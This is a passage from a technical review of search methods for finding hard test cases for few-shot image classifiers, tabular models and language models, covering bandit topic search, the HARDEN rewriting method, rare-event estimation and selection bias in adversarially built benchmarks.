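The three methods differ greatly in how useful they are to a tester who doesn't intend to retrain the model. Collins and colleagues' weights add nothing for this tester, who can more simply measure the average loss on each group in the fixed list and sort the groups by it. This would identify the 33.9% alphabet without any search.

Wang and colleagues' generator can map where a frozen model performs poorly, over ranges too large to test point by point. But it needs task identifiers, which they acknowledge few-shot classification may lack. Hand-written rules could supply some. For image tasks, a generator might vary the number of classes, their similarity and the share of support images taken from the side, then draw the images at random. It would find combinations of known causes of difficulty, but not the harmful, ordinary-looking images that Agarwal and colleagues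 found.

The gap search produces the most useful result for a tester, a list of settings on which some other method does better. The estimated gaps need checking on fresh tables because they are biased upward. Taking the lowest loss of seven rivals on each table favours a rival that happened to do well on the test rows, and choosing the largest of 100 estimated gaps adds to the bias.

In *RAD-TFM*, the search favoured tables with many numerical features for genomics, and small, noisy, mostly categorical tables for healthcare. These results may simply reflect what real data in these fields look like, since the hard distribution Q is the reference probability P multiplied by a factor for the gap. The gaps themselves, or Q divided by P, would better show the model's weaknesses.

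An earlier version of the model can also serve as a rival. After five rounds of training, Peroni and colleagues added the original TabPFN to the rivals, and for a few rounds the search found larger gaps than before. They take this as a sign that the new model had become worse on some kinds of table. Comparing any updated model with its earlier version in this way could reveal lost abilities, even when the average score has risen.

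The search can find only tasks that its generator can produce. On foreign-exchange data, where the order of events matters, Peroni and colleagues found that their original generators covered the real tables poorly and that training on the hard settings didn't help. Adding a generator for data that change over time gave a modest improvement. A test with only the original generators could have shown no serious gap without trying a table that resembled the real ones.

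## Searching for hard test cases for language models

Large language models can learn a task from a few labelled examples without changing their weights, as TabPFN does with a table. Researchers call this in-context learning. The user puts the examples (the support set) into the prompt, followed by a new input (from the query set), and the model continues the text with an answer.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) uses a typical prompt format to sort news articles into four categories. Each prompt begins with an instruction that names the categories, then gives example articles with their categories, and ends with a new article whose category is blank. A separate program then reads the category from the model's output.

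Unlike the image classifiers, a language model can attempt the task with no examples, because the instruction describes it. The order of the examples also matters, because a language model processes them as a sequence, whereas a prototype is an average and is the same in any order. Eight examples have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and each gives a different prompt.

### How far accuracy moves with the examples

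Language models' sensitivity to the order of few-shot examples has been known since GPT-3. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites two early studies. Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and Lu and colleagues (2022) found that bad orders could reduce accuracy almost to chance.

Li and colleagues compared the effect of reordering the examples in a prompt with the effect of choosing different examples. For each model and dataset, they drew ten sets of examples and arranged each set in the same ten orders, which gave 100 prompts. Across 15 models, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points between orders of the same examples and 2.25 points between different examples in the same order. If accuracies are Gaussian, the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about six points,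 and the best and worst of ten sets by about seven. GPT-5 nano, one of the 15 models, was slightly more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to the choice of examples (1.98 points).

They also searched for good orders by trying 128 at random and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on separate development questions. A tester could search for harmful orders in the same way by keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. An order that worked well on one set of maths problems did no better than average on another, so the tester would probably have to repeat the search for every dataset.

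Adding examples can also hurt. Dwivedi and Soni measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed and false assignments for each category, on 200 news articles:

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.781 |
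| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.695 |

Drops of 18 or 27 points are too large to come from the choice of 200 articles. But each column uses a single fixed set of examples, so the effect of the number of examples can't be separated from the effect of those particular ones. Some of the variation may also come from errors in reading the models' answers rather than from classification. Llama 3.3 sometimes answered in a full sentence, and its scores were far too low until Dwivedi and Soni corrected the program that extracts the category from the answer. They mark only that model's scores as corrected.

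The newest evidence suggests that larger, more recent models are much less sensitive to changes in their worked examples. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the worked examples while keeping them correct, and left the queries unedited. To test classifying sentences as positive or negative, they changed examples such as "I can say this film is wonderful" to "I can't say this film is wonderful" and updated the label. With all 32 examples edited, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%, while the accuracy of the largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, both released in 2026, barely changed.

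This resembles the image tasks with mismatched viewpoints. Using neutral statements as examples, such as one about the sun rising in the east, did much less harm than using negated sentences. The small models therefore seem to be misled by the negated sentences, rather than merely lacking good examples.

Qiu and colleagues also added irrelevant facts to the worked examples for logic puzzles and shuffled the premises. Accuracy on the hardest puzzles was as follows:

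| Model | No examples (%) | 8 original examples (%) | 8 edited examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |

The two largest recent models lost about a point or less. Gemma 4 31B did slightly better without any examples. These results cover only one kind of edit per task, so a search for the most harmful examples in a large pool might still find sets that lower the larger models' scores.

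Long worked solutions may be an exception to the trend towards stability. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 examples. As the number of examples grew, their order mattered less on classification tasks but more on maths and story-reasoning tasks, where each example includes its reasoning. This held for Qwen2.5 14B and for Qwen3 14B, which can reason at length before answering. The estimates of the spread between orders are rough because the study used only five random orders. A better order of 64 examples raised accuracy on one maths task by 5.42 points.

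Studies of practical applications also find that the choice of examples matters. *TraceLLM* (2026), which links software requirements to related documents, reports that scores varied by 0.03 to 0.08 between five random sets of examples, even after five runs of each set. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) found that, with the number of examples fixed at three, the choice of examples affected how well Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B extracted information from scanned forms.

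None of these studies varied the worked examples for the leading commercial models. The closest measurement comes from *Medmarks* (2026), which shuffled the answer options of multiple-choice questions in a small medical dataset. The spread in Grok 4's scores was 0.11 when the options were shuffled and 0.02 when the same order was repeated. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the spread was 0.05 with shuffling, and 0.03 and 0.02 respectively without it. Strong models can therefore be affected by a change that keeps a question's meaning the same, but these results don't show how they respond to different worked examples.

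### Searching without gradients

Two recent methods search for hard inputs to language models instead of harmful worked examples. One looks for topics whose texts are hard to translate or whose questions are hard to answer. The other rewrites existing test questions to make them harder. Neither produces few-shot tasks in the strict sense, because neither chooses a support set for the model to learn from.

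FastDiffSel got its gradient from adjustable weights on a fixed pool of images, but these two searches have no such weights. Words change in discrete steps, the score may come from a second language model that judges the answer, and a commercial model usually returns only text, not its internal calculations. A web search partway through would also break the chain of derivatives.

The search uses a record of scores instead of a gradient. It tries an input, scores the model's answer, and uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. Agarwal and colleagues' greedy search also worked this way, but it could try every candidate in a pool of 400. The newer searches can't try every possible text, so they need a rule for dividing a limited number of trials between new ideas and promising old ones.

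### Topics as arms of a bandit

Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, treated the search for hard test cases as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must decide which slot machine arm to pull next without knowing the machines' payouts. Here each arm is a topic, a pull draws one text from that topic, and the payout is how badly models handle it.

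For translation, a language model divided five broad subjects, such as business and law, into ever narrower ones, ending with about 3,000 topics. To sample a topic, Gemini searched the web and extracted a passage of 20 to 40 words. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 then translated the English passage into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each translation from 0 to 100 using the GEMBA-SQA method, and the difficulty was 100 minus the average grade.

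The most successful search rule was epsilon-greedy. At each step, the search does one of two things:

- with probability ε, it samples a random topic that it has not tried yet;
- otherwise, it samples the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, skipping any that has reached a cap on its number of samples.

Suppose that there are five topics, ε is 0.5 and the cap is three samples. A run of eight steps might go as follows:

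| Step | Choice | Topic | Difficulty of the text | Topic's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New topic | Cooking | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | Hardest so far | Cooking | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | New topic | Court procedure | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | Hardest so far | Court procedure | 24 | 21 |
| 5 | New topic | Property law | 35 | 35 |
| 6 | Hardest so far | Property law | 27 | 31 |
| 7 | Hardest so far | Property law | 28 | 30 |
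| 8 | Hardest so far | Court procedure | 18 | 20 |

The search returns property law, with an average of 30. Cooking looked hard after one unusual text, but less so after a second sample. At step 8, the search goes back to the runner-up because property law has reached its cap. It never tries football or tourism, so it would miss the hardest topic if it were one of those two.

Random search often chooses topics like cooking in this example. After 6,000 samples, about two per topic, the ten topics it ranked hardest had an average difficulty of 35.8 in those samples but only 16.6 when measured on more texts. For epsilon-greedy's top ten, the estimated and actual difficulty were both 24.0. Xu and colleagues describe the actual figure as independently measured, but the exact match suggests that it comes from the same texts. Their collection has only 25 texts per topic, and once the search has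 drawn them all, the two averages must be equal. Testing on new texts from the ten topics would show how much of their measured difficulty was due to luck.

### What the 6% and the 100-fold saving mean

Xu and colleagues say that epsilon-greedy finds the most difficult topics while exploring 6% of the search space. In a different comparison, they say it does so at a hundredth of the cost of exhaustive evaluation.

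The 6% is a share of the samples, not of the topics. The search used 4,500 of a possible 75,000 samples (3,000 topics with 25 samples each), which is a 17-fold reduction rather than a 100-fold one. With the search's ε of 0.7, about 3,150 of the 4,500 steps would be attempts to try a new topic, enough to visit nearly all of the topics once.

They report that the search was then within 0.1 of the highest possible average difficulty for ten topics. A table in their appendix suggests a larger gap, with a difficulty of 23.66 after 5,000 samples against a maximum of 24.56.

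The 100-fold saving from epsilon-greedy is relative to random search. Epsilon-greedy reached a difficulty of 19.7 after 20,000 samples, which cost $104. Random search reached only 18.2 after two million samples, which cost $10,403. The result for two million samples comes from a simulation with artificial topics, since the real collection has only 75,000 texts. At the same price per sample, scoring all 75,000 would cost about $390, far less than the random search, and would identify the ten hardest topics in the collection outright.

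Even a 17-fold reduction in samples would cut the cost less than fourfold. Most of the cost is web searches at 3.5 cents each, and about three searches yield all 25 texts for a topic. Visiting each of 3,000 topics once would still take at least 3,000 searches, or $105, compared with $390 for everything.

### What the bandit search found

The five hardest topics were all about law: the difference between prison and jail (39.5), leasehold estates (29.6), a form of future property right called a reversion (29.5), the transfer of cases between courts (21.2) and victim impact statements (21.0). The hardest part of a 2025 translation competition scored 17.3, and its texts were about five times as long.

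Translation software struggled most with the topic of prisons and jails, which few people would have guessed. Some of the difficulty may lie in the languages themselves. If a language doesn't have separate words for "prison" and "jail", even a professional may find no fully accurate translation. A high score doesn't show whether a better translation exists.

The topics were largely hard for all three translation systems. The ten hardest topics for Gemini ranked about 31st on average for Gemma and 10th for Google Translate, out of roughly 3,000. Agreement between languages was weaker. The ten hardest topics for German ranked 345th on average for Chinese.

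Because the search keeps whatever scores badly, it can also exploit faults in the grading. Xu and colleagues tested this by guiding the search with MetricX, a separate model trained to assess translations, and measuring the chosen topics with both methods:

| Score guiding the search | Difficulty by MetricX | Difficulty by GEMBA-SQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the search) | 3.56 | 8.03 |
| MetricX | 20.1 | 5.74 |
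| GEMBA-SQA | 12.7 | 23.6 |
| Average of both | 15.3 | 18.0 |

The search guided by MetricX found texts that received poor MetricX scores but that Gemini rated easier than average. Guiding the search with GEMBA-SQA raised both scores, which is better evidence that the translations were worse. Averaging the two graders' scores is sensible, but it doesn't correct errors that both graders share.

For question answering, the search covered 5,160 fields of knowledge with 25 subtopics each, about 129,000 in all. Gemini wrote factual questions and answers from web pages. The score was the average error of three versions of Gemini: one that answered directly, one that reasoned first and one that could search the web. Epsilon-greedy came close to the hardest possible selection after testing about 13,000 subtopics, or 10%. Xu and colleagues treat Gemini's written answers as correct. If a written answer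 is wrong, a model's correct answer counts as an error, and the search is more likely to select that subtopic.

### HARDEN: making existing questions harder

In *HARDEN*, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (September 2026) started from questions with known answers, so they didn't need to write new ones. Their search changes the input and keeps the expected answer fixed. They applied it to three datasets of professional documents. FinQA requires calculations from company reports, PubMedQA requires judging whether a medical study supports a conclusion, and ContractNLI requires judging whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement.

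HARDEN first analyzes a sample of the dataset. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposes eight to eleven ways to make the inputs harder, which Kumaran and colleagues call complexity axes. For FinQA, these include shortening the labels in a table, mixing number formats and adding similar rows that are not needed for the answer. The model also looks up real documents on the web and writes a checklist for judging whether an input looks realistic.

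The search then treats each question separately:

1. Start from the original input.
2. Ask Claude to write 11 variants, each using one of the complexity axes.
3. Discard any variant that fails a check.
4. Give each remaining variant to the tested model ten times and calculate the share of correct answers.
5. Keep the five variants with the lowest scores, and use the lowest as the starting point for the next round.
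6. Stop after four rounds and return the best variant if its score is below the original's. Otherwise, keep the original.

This evolutionary search uses variation and selection instead of a gradient. Later rounds favour axes that have already produced valid, harder variants. Edits can also build on one another, whereas a single rewrite gives only one chance to find a harmful change.

Each variant must pass three feasibility checks. Correctness requires that the evidence for the expected answer is still there, and realism that the input could plausibly occur in the field. Claude judges correctness and realism three times each, and the majority decides. Validity requires that the benchmark can still run the case, which ordinary code verifies. HARDEN also rejects any variant that the model never answers correctly, because the task may be broken. This discards some real failures, since a model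 with a true accuracy of 10% on a variant has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

In one ContractNLI case, a confidentiality agreement doesn't specify whether the parties must return or destroy information when the agreement ends. HARDEN added formal introductory clauses and addresses for notices but left the operative terms alone. The largest tested model answered correctly in all ten attempts before the change and in three after it.

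Kumaran and colleagues ran the search with 200 questions from each dataset and three sizes of Qwen3.5, with the models' reasoning mode switched off:

| Dataset | 35B model | 122B model | 397B model | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 71.6% → 49.4% | 72.4% → 59.6% | 73.8% → 60.5% | 16.1 points |
| PubMedQA | 76.1% → 50.4% | 77.7% → 33.5% | 76.8% → 37.9% | 36.3 points |
| ContractNLI | 70.5% → 53.8% | 72.9% → 54.3% | 71.4% → 60.0% | 15.6 points |

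The headline result, an average fall in accuracy of 22.7%, is in percentage points. Accuracy fell from about 74% to 51%, a relative fall of 31%. This figure compares HARDEN's questions with the original ones, although the abstract describes it as a comparison with simpler methods. The maximum fall of 49.9%, also in points, is relative to a simpler method. The 122B model scored 83.4% on PubMedQA questions that Claude had rewritten once with web access, and 33.5% on HARDEN's.

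A single rewrite barely changed accuracy on FinQA and ContractNLI and raised it on PubMedQA, so feedback from the tested model seems essential. But HARDEN selected from up to 44 variants per question, while the simpler methods had only one. Giving the simpler methods 44 independent attempts per question and keeping the hardest result would show whether evolution improves on repeated attempts.

Choosing among many variants also makes the results look stronger than they are. The reported accuracies appear to use the same ten answers that guided the selection. If a model answered a question correctly 90% of the time and no edit had any effect, the lowest of 44 scores, each based on ten answers, would still average about 65%. Questions that the model always answers correctly aren't subject to this error, so its overall size is uncertain. Testing the final variants with new answers would remove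 this error.

The search also takes a lot of compute, because 44 variants with ten answers each require up to 440 answers per question, in addition to Claude's rewriting and checking.

Claude both writes and checks the variants, so whether the questions are still valid depends mainly on Claude. Kumaran and colleagues compared its judgements with those of people who worked in relevant fields. On realism, Claude and these people agreed in 85% of PubMedQA cases but only 51.7% of FinQA cases. To test correctness, the researchers showed people 40 rewritten questions, half of which Claude's check had rejected, and the majority accepted 39 of them. Either the check was too strict or people missed real errors. In a second test on 21 FinQA questions, many of them deliberately broken, the check agreed with the researchers' judgement in 85.7% of cases. This suggests it can detect broken questions in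 FinQA, but there is no such test for PubMedQA, where accuracy fell the most.

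## What failures found by search show, and what they do not

If a search finds a support set with which a model scores 5%, the model really did score 5% with those support images on those queries. People who read such a result usually want to conclude more. They may assume that the failure is common, that it would recur with other queries, that other models share it, that its cause is known, or that a better model could have succeeded. A search alone doesn't establish any of these, and researchers have checked them to very different degrees:

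| Case | What varies | Objective | Method | Constraint | Check on validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules for image tasks | Classes or kinds of image | None (the rule defines the difficulty) | Random draws under the rule | Annotations or a class hierarchy | Comparison with tasks that don't follow the rule |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles | Designers' list of difficulties | Human design | At least two people solve each puzzle | Tests on 407 people |
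| Random sampling (Fu and colleagues) | Classes and images | Lowest accuracy in 500 tasks | Random draws | Ordinary task distribution | None beyond the dataset's labels |
| Greedy search (Agarwal and colleagues) | Support images | Lowest query accuracy | One replacement at a time | 400 unaltered candidates per class | Inspection by eye |
| FastDiffSel (Basu and colleagues) | Support images | Highest query loss | One gradient step | Fixed number of images per class | Tests on 13 networks, annotations for three collections |
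| Group weights (Collins and colleagues) | Weights on known groups of tasks | Highest weighted loss | Gradient descent-ascent | Weights add up to 1 | Tests on new groups |
| Task generator (Wang and colleagues) | Task identifiers | Highest average loss | Normalizing flow | Closeness to the original distribution | The constraint itself |
| Gap search (Peroni and colleagues) | Settings for synthetic tables | Largest gap to the best rival | Tree-structured Parzen Estimator | Minimum entropy or a KL limit | Success of a rival, gains on real data |
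| Topic search (Xu and colleagues) | Topics | Highest average difficulty | Epsilon-greedy | Cap on samples per topic | A second automatic grader |
| HARDEN (Kumaran and colleagues) | Wording of the input | Fewest correct answers | Evolutionary search | Expected answer stays the same | Automatic checks, small human comparisons |

### How often the failures occur

Agarwal and colleagues describe harmful support examples as "not prevalent". The 3,335 support sets that scored below 50% in one search don't contradict this, because most of them contained harmful images that the search had already chosen. Three of their searches on miniImageNet tasks show the same effect:

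| Method | Sets scored | Sets below 40% | Share below 40% | Sets at 40% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet-Ridge | 3,592 | 2,795 | 78% | 797 |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 5,188 | 4,403 | 85% | 785 |
| R2D2 | 5,986 | 5,274 | 88% | 712 |

The number of better sets is nearly the same in each search and close to the 799 sets that a search scores in its first two steps. A longer search therefore produces a higher share of failures even if the model is no less reliable.

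The count gives only a lower bound on how often failures occur. The task has about 10¹³ possible support sets, so 3,335 known failures mean the failure rate is at least three in ten billion. The published averages are also consistent with much higher rates. On random 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, MAML averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. The greedy search lowered its accuracy to 5.9% on a typical task, which is 4.7 standard deviations below the mean. If accuracies were Gaussian, about one random task in 650,000 would score that low. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which does not assume a particular distribution, allows up to 4.4% of tasks to score that low.

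Random sampling can measure the rate of common failures but not of very rare ones. If none of 500 random tasks fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the usual 95% limit of 3/n for n tasks. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million random tasks. At the speed of Agarwal and colleagues' search with MetaOptNet-SVM, that would take more than three months on one graphics processor.

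Importance sampling needs fewer draws because it deliberately draws failures more often and then corrects for having done so. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the method for text. For support sets, let p(s) be the probability of set s under ordinary sampling, q(s) its probability under a distribution that favours failures, and F(s) equal 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. Then

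failure rate = Σ p(s) · F(s) = the average of F(s) · p(s)/q(s) over draws from q.

In the nine-set example, the true failure rate is 1/9. Suppose q picks the harmful candidate of each class with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The failing pair then appears in 64% of draws. Each appearance counts as (1/9)/0.64, or 0.174 of a failure, which gives an average of 0.111, the true failure rate.

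This correction doesn't work for greedy search or FastDiffSel, because neither draws support sets with known probabilities. Researchers could adapt FastDiffSel to draw images at random, giving more harmful images a higher probability, instead of always taking the most harmful few. Wang and colleagues' generator already gives an exact density for every task, so the failures it finds could be reweighted directly.

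The correction works only if q covers every kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term under-coverage for cases where q misses some. Suppose that 1% of ordinary support sets fail because of viewpoint and another 1% because of lighting, but a search has found only the viewpoint failures. As a result, q draws viewpoint failures half the time and lighting failures once in 10,000 draws. About nine in ten runs of 1,000 draws contain no lighting failure, and they give an estimate of 1% instead of 2%. Most of the remaining runs contain one lighting failure, which counts as 100 failures and raises the estimate to 11%.

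The effective sample size, a standard warning sign, doesn't reveal the more common error. Arnold and colleagues, who used such weights to change which tasks a model trains on, calculated it as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight p/q of each draw. In the example, it is about 100 when the run includes a lighting failure and about 510 when the run includes none, so the estimate looks more trustworthy when it has missed half of the failures.

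Another approach divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used it to estimate how often small language models output a particular unlikely token, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The method, adaptive multilevel splitting, relies on

P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level).

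For support sets, it could work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random support sets and keep the 100 with the lowest accuracy.
2. Use the highest accuracy among those 100 as the threshold.
3. Copy them until there are 1,000 again, and try random image swaps in each copy, accepting a swap only if accuracy stays at or below the threshold.
4. Keep the worst 100 again, and repeat until the accuracy is low enough to count as failure.

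Each round multiplies the estimated rate by 0.1, so six rounds reach a rate of one in a million. With 20 attempted swaps per copy, this takes about 100,000 evaluations. In the ideal case the error is about 25%, and plain sampling needs nearly 20 million draws to be as precise. Parulekar and Liu had to approximate the distribution of the models' internal activations, which can bias their estimates. This problem does not arise with support sets, because the ordinary rule for sampling them is known exactly.

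Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to small and large language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem likely, based on the model's internal representations, to end in the failure.

Parulekar and Liu also show that the choice of the best estimator depends on the cost of errors. Suppose that the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶. An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while an estimate of 10⁻⁴ has one of about 10⁻⁸. Squared error therefore prefers the estimator that found nothing by a factor of about 10,000. Their alternative measures the loss of an estimate p̂ when the true rate is r by

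loss = ∫ (t − r) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero, and an α above 1.5 penalizes underestimates more than equally large overestimates. The splitting method did best in the one-layer and four-layer models when the loss penalized both errors about equally. Another method that tended to overestimate could do best when the loss penalized underestimates much more, as it would in an audit for dangerous failures.

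All these rates assume that support images are independent random draws, and in practice they often aren't. Someone who teaches a phone to recognise a set of keys may take all five pictures on the same table, in the same light. Suppose a fifth of all pictures of an object show it from the side. The chance that all five support pictures are side views is one in 3,125 if they are independent, but one in five if they come from one session and share a viewpoint. A support set that is very rare under random sampling may therefore be common in use.

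This strengthens the case for searching, but it doesn't show that searched sets resemble the ones people make. Greedy search chooses the worst image of each class separately, often from unrelated photographs, whereas someone who takes all the support pictures in one kitchen may also take the queries there. Estimating a meaningful failure rate requires a task distribution that reflects how people collect examples. ORBIT is a possible starting point because it records which user filmed each video. Basu and colleagues drew each of their rule-built ORBIT tasks from a single user.

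### The part played by chance

The queries that guide a search usually also provide the final score, so the search may select a support set partly because it happened to do badly on those particular queries. If a model's true accuracy is a and there are n queries, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). Suppose that every support set has a true accuracy of 70%, and the errors are independent. The lowest measured accuracy would be about:

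| Queries | Lowest of 500 sets | Lowest of 4,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 47% |
| 250 | 61% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 65% |

With 50 queries, chance alone could produce an apparent drop of 20 points among 500 equally good sets. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 queries and scored about 4,000 sets in one search, where chance explains a drop of about five points. By comparison, MetaOptNet-SVM's accuracy on CIFAR-FS fell by 66 points. The effect of chance is probably even smaller than the table's estimates, because all the sets are scored on the same queries and many differ by only one image.

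Chance is more of a concern for Hard-Meta-Dataset++. Basu and colleagues used ten queries per class in their CURE-OR analysis, or 50 for a five-class task. FastDiffSel doesn't score hundreds of support sets and keep the worst, so the table doesn't apply directly. But it ranks up to 50,000 images using a gradient computed from those same few queries, so some of the images it chooses may hurt performance only on those queries.

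Testing 13 networks doesn't remove this problem, because every network classified the same queries that had guided the selection. A support set that is an unusually poor match for those queries could lower all 13 scores. CURE-OR provides some evidence of a more general effect, because the mismatch in viewpoint would also affect new queries from the front or back.

Reporting accuracy on both the queries that guided the search and fresh queries would show how much of the drop was specific to the first set. Agarwal and colleagues could have guided the search with 100 of the 200 query images per class and scored the result on the other 100. The standard error at 5% accuracy would still be about one percentage point. For Hard-Meta-Dataset++, researchers would need to set aside images for fresh queries before the search, because the pool contains every image that isn't a query.

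### Whether other models fail on the same tasks

Tasks selected with one model may be especially hard for that model and its relatives, which may have helped CLIP on Hard-Meta-Dataset++. The five vision transformers that Basu and colleagues tried as selecting models provide some evidence. Two of them used DINO, two used DeiT, a method that learns from labelled ImageNet images, and one was CLIP's. Accuracy on the selected tasks, 600 from each Meta-Dataset collection, was as follows:

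| Selecting model | Line drawings (%) | ImageNet (%) | Flowers (%) | Average of ten collections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, DINO | 8.2 | 30.5 | 83.5 | 38.7 |
| ViT-B, DINO | 9.1 | 31.3 | 83.9 | 39.0 |
| ViT-S, DeiT | 11.3 | 34.1 | 83.4 | 40.6 |
| ViT-B, DeiT | 13.2 | 33.2 | 83.6 | 40.7 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 13.1 | 35.4 | 84.1 | 41.1 |

Basu and colleagues don't say which network they scored, and what the results mean depends on this. If each network classified the tasks it had selected, the results don't show that any task is hard for a second network. If the DINO ViT-S classified all of them, tasks selected by very different networks were almost as hard for it as its own. It would then do worst on its own tasks, slightly better on those selected by the other DINO network, and about two points better on the rest, which would suggest that tasks are slightly harder for networks related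 to the one that selected them.

Research on language has tested this kind of bias more directly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made four test sets harder, using each of 18 language models in turn to select the examples. In two of the sets, the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the second contradicts the first. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

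Their method, AFLite, fine-tunes the selecting model on part of the training data and uses it to embed every example. It then trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these embeddings, removes the test examples that most of them get right, and repeats the process on the rest. Phang and colleagues fully fine-tuned all 18 models separately and scored them on the examples left at the end. A tested model could therefore share its pretraining with the selecting model, but not its fine-tuning.

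The selected examples were harder for nearly all models, not just the one that selected them, and stronger selecting models usually produced harder tests. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before selection. When the strongest model selected the examples, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

But the rankings weren't reliable, because they changed with the model that selected the examples, especially when that model was strong. A model usually fell several places when its own pretrained version had selected the examples, and it never rose. Only the weakest models didn't fall, because they had no room to. Phang and colleagues saw a similar effect in ANLI, for which people wrote examples to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, while RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had tried to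 fool, scored well below chance.

Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for part of the instability. If a filter removes nearly every example the models can solve, they all score close to chance, and a few lucky answers can change the order. On the two sentence tests, accuracies converged to between 35% and 45%. This can explain random changes in rank, but not why models fall so consistently on examples selected using their own pretrained version.

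CLIP's lead on Hard-Meta-Dataset++ could therefore be partly an effect of the selection. The results on ORBIT are evidence against a large effect everywhere, since networks trained on ImageNet did best there despite being closer relatives of the selecting model. A direct test would select one set of tasks with DINO and another with CLIP, then score both networks on both sets. With invented accuracies, the results might be:

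| Selecting model | DINO's accuracy | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 40% | 48% |
| CLIP | 46% | 42% |

On the tasks selected using DINO, CLIP leads by eight points. Over both networks' sets of tasks, CLIP averages 45% and DINO 43%, so the fair lead is two points. The other six points ((48 + 46 − 40 − 42)/2) are the average penalty for testing a network on tasks selected using that network.

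Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to select its examples. They also suggest selecting examples with several different models at once. This would spread the penalty more evenly but take more computation, and it wouldn't remove examples with doubtful labels.

### What causes the failures

The difficult support sets in CURE-OR contained many side views, but that doesn't prove the viewpoint made them difficult. FastDiffSel ranks images by their embeddings and has no information about viewpoint. Side views might, for example, show less of an object's label or fill less of the picture. If either property lowers the network's accuracy, the search will select side views even if the angle itself has no effect.

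The rule-built tasks, in which mismatched viewpoints lowered accuracy, are a better test because the researchers chose the viewpoints themselves. But replacing front views with side views also changes whatever else varies with viewpoint, so the results show that these changes together lower accuracy, but not which of them is responsible. That is enough for many practical decisions, such as whether to photograph an object from several sides, because doing so would also make all of these changes together.

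Researchers could measure how much of the difficulty comes from viewpoint by taking a CURE-OR support set found by search and replacing only its side views with front views of the same objects. They would also need a control that replaces the same number of images at random without changing the viewpoint, because almost any replacement makes a deliberately harmful set less harmful. Suppose accuracy is 70% with random support sets, 25% with the searched set, 40% after the side views are replaced and 35% after the control replacement. Replacing the side views would recover 15 of the 45 points lost, but the control would recover 10, so only five would come from viewpoint.

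### Whether the tasks can be solved

Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Basu and colleagues report how well people do on the tasks their searches found. Low model accuracy on these tasks could therefore mean that the support images don't contain enough information for anyone to identify the classes.

When a model scores far below the 20% expected from guessing, a lack of information in the support set is unlikely to be the only cause. If the predictions were independent, even the worst of 4,000 uninformative support sets would score about 15% on 1,000 queries. To score only 2.9%, the model must place many queries of the same class near one another and then give them the wrong label.

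Below-chance accuracy is weaker evidence that a task is solvable than it may seem. Reversing every answer in a two-class task with 0% accuracy gives 100%, but in a five-class task with 2.9% accuracy, rejecting the model's answer and guessing among the other four classes gives only 24.3%. If the model labelled nearly all the snails as telephones, nearly all the telephones as beds and so on, swapping the labels would give almost perfect accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report which wrong classes the model chose. In any case, someone who has only the support set wouldn't know that the answers need correcting.

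The network's embeddings can separate the five classes given 400 labelled images of each, but that doesn't show that one badly chosen image per class is enough to find the right boundaries. A second network or a person succeeding with the same five images would be better evidence.

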